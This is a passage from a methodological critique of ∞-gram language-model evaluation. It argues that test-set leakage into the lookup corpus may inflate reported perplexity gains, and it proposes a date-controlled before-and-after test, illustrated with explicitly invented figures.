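Liu and colleagues also compared counts from the whole Pile with counts from only the part that matched the domain of the test text. The improvement was roughly the same, and they conclude that almost all of it came from in-domain data. A shortage of such data cannot explain the drop on the new articles, because both corpora include Wikipedia. But the finding does not rule out leakage. Most copies are in-domain too, so a gain from missed copies would look the same as a gain from related text. Forked files are in the GitHub part, quoted emails in the Enron part and earlier revisions in the Wikipedia part.

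New articles often contain names that the corpus lacks. Suppose an article describes a company called Velmora Systems, founded in 2023. After a few mentions, a neural model can predict "Systems" after "Velmora" because the pair appeared earlier in the article. The ∞-gram model takes its counts only from the lookup corpus, so it makes the same mistake at every mention.

If this were the main cause, the gain should shrink as the articles get further from the cutoff. The gain from simple interpolation shows no such trend. The forest's gains were smaller in July and August than in April and June, but they vary too much to show a steady decline. Llama-2's own perplexity fell between April and August, although growing unfamiliarity should have raised it. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because many new articles cover old subjects and the mix of subjects may have changed from month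 to month.

Liu and colleagues chose the interpolation weights for the Pile using its validation set, but they do not say how they chose the weights for the new articles. If they reused the Pile's weights, a modest drop in the accuracy of sparse estimates could have eliminated the gain.

For example, suppose the neural model gives the predicted token a probability of 0.5. If sparse estimates are right 75% of the time, the best weight is 0.5, and interpolation lowers perplexity on those tokens by 12%. If they are right only 63% of the time on new text, the same weight brings no gain, and the best weight, 0.26, would lower perplexity by only 3%. So poor tuning could have hidden a small gain, but not one as large as the original.

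The 0% gain in July is consistent with reused weights, since weights tuned on that month's articles would normally give at least a small gain. The random forest's better results also suggest that the simple weights were too crude. But Liu and colleagues report the forest's results only for the new articles. It would probably have raised the gain on the Pile too, so comparing its 3 to 20% with the Pile's 21 to 23% understates the drop.

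The published comparison changes the domain, the date and possibly the source of the weights at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

### A before-and-after test

A better test would keep the domain and the weights the same and change only the date. It could use three sets of Wikipedia articles: one created in the year before the lookup corpus's cutoff, one in the first year after it, and one in the second year after it. Only the first set can have copies in the corpus. The difference between the other two would show how quickly the gain shrinks as topics become less familiar.

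1. Choose a neural model whose training data end before the earliest article in any of the sets, so that all three are equally new to it.
2. Take each article's text as it stood 30 days after its creation, because older articles are usually longer and more polished. Match the sets by subject and length, and clean them in the same way. Leave out articles created within a month or two of the cutoff, since different parts of a corpus can end on different dates.
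3. Tune the weights on separate articles created after the cutoff, then use the same weights for all three sets.
4. Score every set without a filter and again at several filter strengths. Subtracting the flagged documents' counts avoids a new index for each one.

If topics drift at a steady pace, the drop from the first set to the second consists of one year's drift plus the effect of leakage. The drop from the second set to the third is drift alone. The contribution of leakage is then:

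leakage = (before − first year after) − (first year after − second year after)

The next table applies this to invented figures for the share of the gap closed.

| Documents removed | Before the cutoff | First year after | Second year after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 9% | 7% | 37 points |
| At least 80% of the document's 13-grams match | 16% | 9% | 7% | 5 points |
| Contains half of an evaluation passage's 8-grams | 12% | 8% | 6% | 2 points |
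| Shares any 13-gram | 7% | 5% | 3% | 0 points |

In this example, the 80% rule leaves five points of leakage. The strictest rule leaves none, but it cuts the gain on articles from the first year after the cutoff from 9% to 5%. Those articles have no copies in the corpus, so the four lost points came from ordinary related text. The passage rule removes most of the leakage and lowers that gain by one point.

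Tuning the weights separately for each set and rescoring would show how much the choice of weights matters. Repeating the whole test on another kind of text would show the effect of domain. Scientific papers with a recorded date of first submission would work well, but code would not, because a new repository can consist almost entirely of old files.

The researcher should also record the change in log-probability for every token, since an average doesn't show where the gain comes from. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found that interpolating with retrieved text raised perplexity on most tokens of the WikiText-103 test set, but the average still improved because perplexity fell sharply on a smaller number. If a few articles supply most of the extra gain on text from before the cutoff, they probably have copies in the corpus. To calculate margins of error, the researcher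 should resample whole articles, because one copied article can produce hundreds of large gains.

Another version of the test would keep the evaluation articles fixed and change the corpus. Common Crawl publishes regular snapshots, so a researcher could score the same articles using snapshots taken before they were written, then add later ones. The topics, the neural model and the weights would stay the same. If the later snapshots brought a larger gain than the same amount of additional older text would, the difference must come from copies of the articles or from other new pages on the same subjects. Tracing the long matches to their sources would help to tell these apart. The compressed index that Xu and colleagues built makes it practical to search collections of this size for copies, though a suffix array would be better for scoring every token.
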